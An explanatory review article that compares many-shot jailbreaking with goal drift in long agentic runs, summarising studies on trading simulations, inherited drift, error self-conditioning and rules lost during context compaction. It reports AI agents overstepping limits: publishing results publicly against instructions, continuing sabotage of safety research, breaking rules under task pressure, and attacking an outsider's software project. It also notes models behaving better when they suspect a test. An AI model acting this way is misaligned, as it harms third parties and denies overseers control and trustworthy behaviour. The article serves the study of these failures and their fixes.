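OpenAI has since reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company described further updates that help the model detect signs of risk that build up gradually. Missing these signs is a somewhat different problem from weakened refusals, because a model can follow its safety training and still give a bad answer if it fails to connect a worrying remark with something the user wrote an hour earlier.

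## Is drift in long agentic runs the same phenomenon?

In an agentic run, a model takes many steps with tools, such as searching files or running code, and each step adds to its context. Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its original goal during such a run. For example, a coding agent told to change only certain files might gradually start editing others. As in many-shot jailbreaking, a model that would behave well with a short context behaves worse with a long one, but the two cases otherwise appear to have little in common.

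| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Drift in an agentic run |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the history? | An attacker | Mostly the agent, with additions from users and tools |
| What does it show? | Hundreds of violations | Usually ordinary work |
| Is anyone attacking? | Yes | Usually not |
| What gives way? | A refusal learned in training | A goal or rule stated in the context |

The most important difference may be that a trained refusal stays in the weights however long the prompt grows, whereas an agent's goal often exists only as text near the start of its context, where later text can outweigh it or push it out. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that a run with many steps doesn't necessarily produce a long context, because the software around the model may summarise or discard earlier steps.

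If in-context learning causes both many-shot jailbreaking and agentic drift, the content of the history should matter much more than its length. A long history of good behaviour should do little harm and might even help, since the agent could copy it. Bad behaviour in the history should lead to more of it, even if nobody planted it there. But copying can't explain an agent's first lapse, because the history doesn't yet contain any bad behaviour.

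### Drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage investments in a simulated stock market. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) gave each agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. The team scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing how much of its budget the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal with and without this pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

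All four agents drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. More forceful wording removed nearly all of this drift.

The forceful wording was not enough to prevent drift in a harder version, where agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards their real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were following instructions when they pursued profit, but they had difficulty stopping afterwards.

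To find out why, the team changed what filled the profit phase. In one test, they replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents mostly drifted far less than before, and longer filler made little difference. In another test, the team kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with repeated nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies.

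This is what we would expect from copying, an idea Arike and colleagues took partly from the many-shot jailbreaking study. They call pattern-matching the primary mechanism behind goal drift at one point, but elsewhere they call the nonsense test "only suggestive evidence", which seems more accurate. The agents most prone to drift in the original runs tended to drift most in this test too, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also can't buy or sell anything, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted a different goal.

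### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Newer models hardly drift in this simulation when they run it from the beginning. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and five newer models the profit goal and put them under pressure for 30 steps. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted.

The team then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally took it further. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did when the inherited run included a planned switch of goals after 32 steps.

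So several models kept to their goal after a long clean history but drifted after a long bad one, as a shared mechanism predicts. But the models inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks along with the text, and in the runs with a switch of goals, many put new money into the right stocks without selling the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could be inertia as much as copying. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first and faced pressure to put the sickest first. There, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably under pressure after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

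A history of good behaviour can apparently also lead a model to act wrongly once that behaviour no longer fits. When the team replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correct earlier decisions lead an agent to break a policy when a new case merely looks like the old ones.

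*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four Claude models on safety research in simulated AI companies. None sabotaged the research unprompted. The institute then started them partway through runs in which another model had begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The earlier sabotage therefore made three of the four models more likely to sabotage the research, but they usually didn't continue it. When asked, all four could tell these scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

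The cause of the first lapse also seems to matter. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the Kimi model recovered from a violation after a neutral follow-up 62% of the time, but only 20% of the time if an employee's appeal to save money had led to the violation. The number of bad examples in the context would not predict this gap.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A long run can fail without any drift. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls to half after about 69 steps.

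Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but their accuracy fell as the run went on.

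To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, the team rewrote the history so that a chosen share of past answers was wrong. They judged each turn only on whether the model correctly updated the previous total, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. With a perfect history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose, even in these large models.

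Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They suggest that it has the same cause as in-context learning, because in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of its context. They also found that it was stronger in larger models, just as larger Claude 2.0 models tended to be more susceptible to many-shot jailbreaking. These similarities are more specific than the fact that both effects depend on earlier context, but making mistakes in addition is very different from ceasing to refuse harmful requests.

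Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Those that think before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, so they are less likely to continue patterns in the context. Another is that their earlier reasoning no longer appears in the context, so they work out each turn afresh. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a similar difference with a rule about locked files. Agents that acted directly broke the rule increasingly often as the episode went on, while violations stayed low among agents that reasoned first.

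Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier turns helped models that don't reason. But clearing the context also removes the information about what went wrong, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out in a study of small agents that repeat a tool call that has just failed.

### Persistence and forgotten instructions

Other failures in long runs look less like copying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. In one case it was told to post its results only internally, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead and published them on a public site. OpenAI paused access after incidents like this and restored it on a limited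 basis with new training and monitoring.

The model kept its objective but dropped the limits on how to pursue it, which is almost the reverse of goal drift. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to persistence, not to earlier violations in the context.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Some drift may therefore be forgetting, which developers can reduce through training. However, OpenAI gives no figures, and the models may also have been copying earlier lapses in the same runs.

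The same uncertainty affects Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), which tracked how well models followed individual rules over 25 turns. Qwen 3.5 complied with one prohibition 60% of the time at turn 5 but only 10% at turn 25, though it followed four others at least 90% of the time. Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, in which an old instruction carries less weight as the context fills. But the model may also have been copying its own earlier lapses. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues use a model in which drift settles at a steady level instead of growing without limit, and they found that reminders of the goal lowered that level.

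An agent may also break a rule because it discovers that it can't finish the task otherwise. In an example from *Agentic Pressure* (2026), an agent had to plan a trip that reached Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried again. It began to treat the ban on flying as negotiable only after these attempts. It had complied until then, so its history contained no violation to copy.

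Persistence also raised violations in most comparisons in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tested 12 models on realistic office work. On average, the models broke rules stated in documents 32% of the time without persistence and 44% with it. For rules stated by the user, the rates were 5% and 9%.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a real incident from a UK AISI cybersecurity test, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider's software project after wrongly stating that the owner was simulated. The researchers restarted the run in a safe simulation, from a summary of the work up to the attack, and added up to 16 clarifications that the owner was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with most of the clarifications in place,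 it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

Copying might explain this, since the summary described an attack already in preparation. But the team also ran 100 simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts at an assigned task. Mythos 5 went on to attempt an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for six other models. (Some of the newer models often suspected an alignment test, so their low rates may be flattering.)

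Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. They call their evidence for this fairly indirect because they lack information about the training. All these models were reasoning at high settings, but this did not prevent the attacks, and Mythos 5 often used its reasoning to justify them. In the Qwen3 models, by contrast, reasoning protected against the models' own past errors. This difference is a good reason to think that more than one mechanism is involved.

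### Rules lost in a summary

When a run approaches the limit of its context window, or a smaller budget set by the developer, the software around the model usually replaces older steps with a short summary. Developers call this compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens during compaction to rules in the older steps, such as a ban on sending email outside the company.

Across seven models and nine tasks, no model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one round of compaction, which replaced the context with a summary, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 runs, the models never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but broke 40% of those that didn't.

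Chen tested one model, GLM-5.1, to check whether length could explain the result. The model never broke the rules in an uncompressed context of about 5,900 tokens. It broke them 60% of the time when given a summary that left them out, and never broke them after Chen put them back. The check is convincing about compaction but provides little evidence about very long contexts, since 5,900 tokens is short by current standards.

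Refusals learned in training mostly survived compaction. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, by an average of only 6 points. A many-shot attack instead overcomes a refusal learned in training, without deleting anything from the context. Compaction might even reduce copying, because a summary can remove most of the examples. The simplest fix for lost rules is to exempt them from the summary and reinsert them after each compaction, which brought violations in Chen's main test back to zero.

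### How much the two have in common

The prediction that bad behaviour leads to more bad behaviour has held up fairly well, except in some reasoning models. The prediction that a long clean history does little harm holds for capable models in the trading and arithmetic tests, and Sun, Liu and Weng found that ordinary tasks made agents safer. That second prediction fails when the agent forgets a rule or finds that the rule prevents it from finishing the task.

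Researchers' explanations partly reflect what they studied. Arike et al. and Sinha et al. favour a link to in-context learning, OpenAI emphasises persistence, Järviniemi et al. suspect a bias towards completing tasks, and Chen blames the summariser. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists the model's values, adversarial pressure and accumulated context as likely factors. These explanations are compatible. For instance, a summary could drop a rule, and the agent could then keep breaking it partly because its first violation is now in the context. An agent's copying of its earlier behaviour probably prolongs or worsens many lapses that began for another reason.

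No published study seems to have run both a many-shot attack and a drift test on the same models. If the two share a mechanism, the models whose refusals weaken fastest as examples accumulate should also be the most likely to continue another model's drift. Training that flattens the many-shot curve, as Ackerman and Panickssery's did in Llama, should also make a model better at correcting a run that has gone wrong. GPT-5.1 would be useful to include in such a study because it resisted inherited drift better than any other model Menon and colleagues tested.
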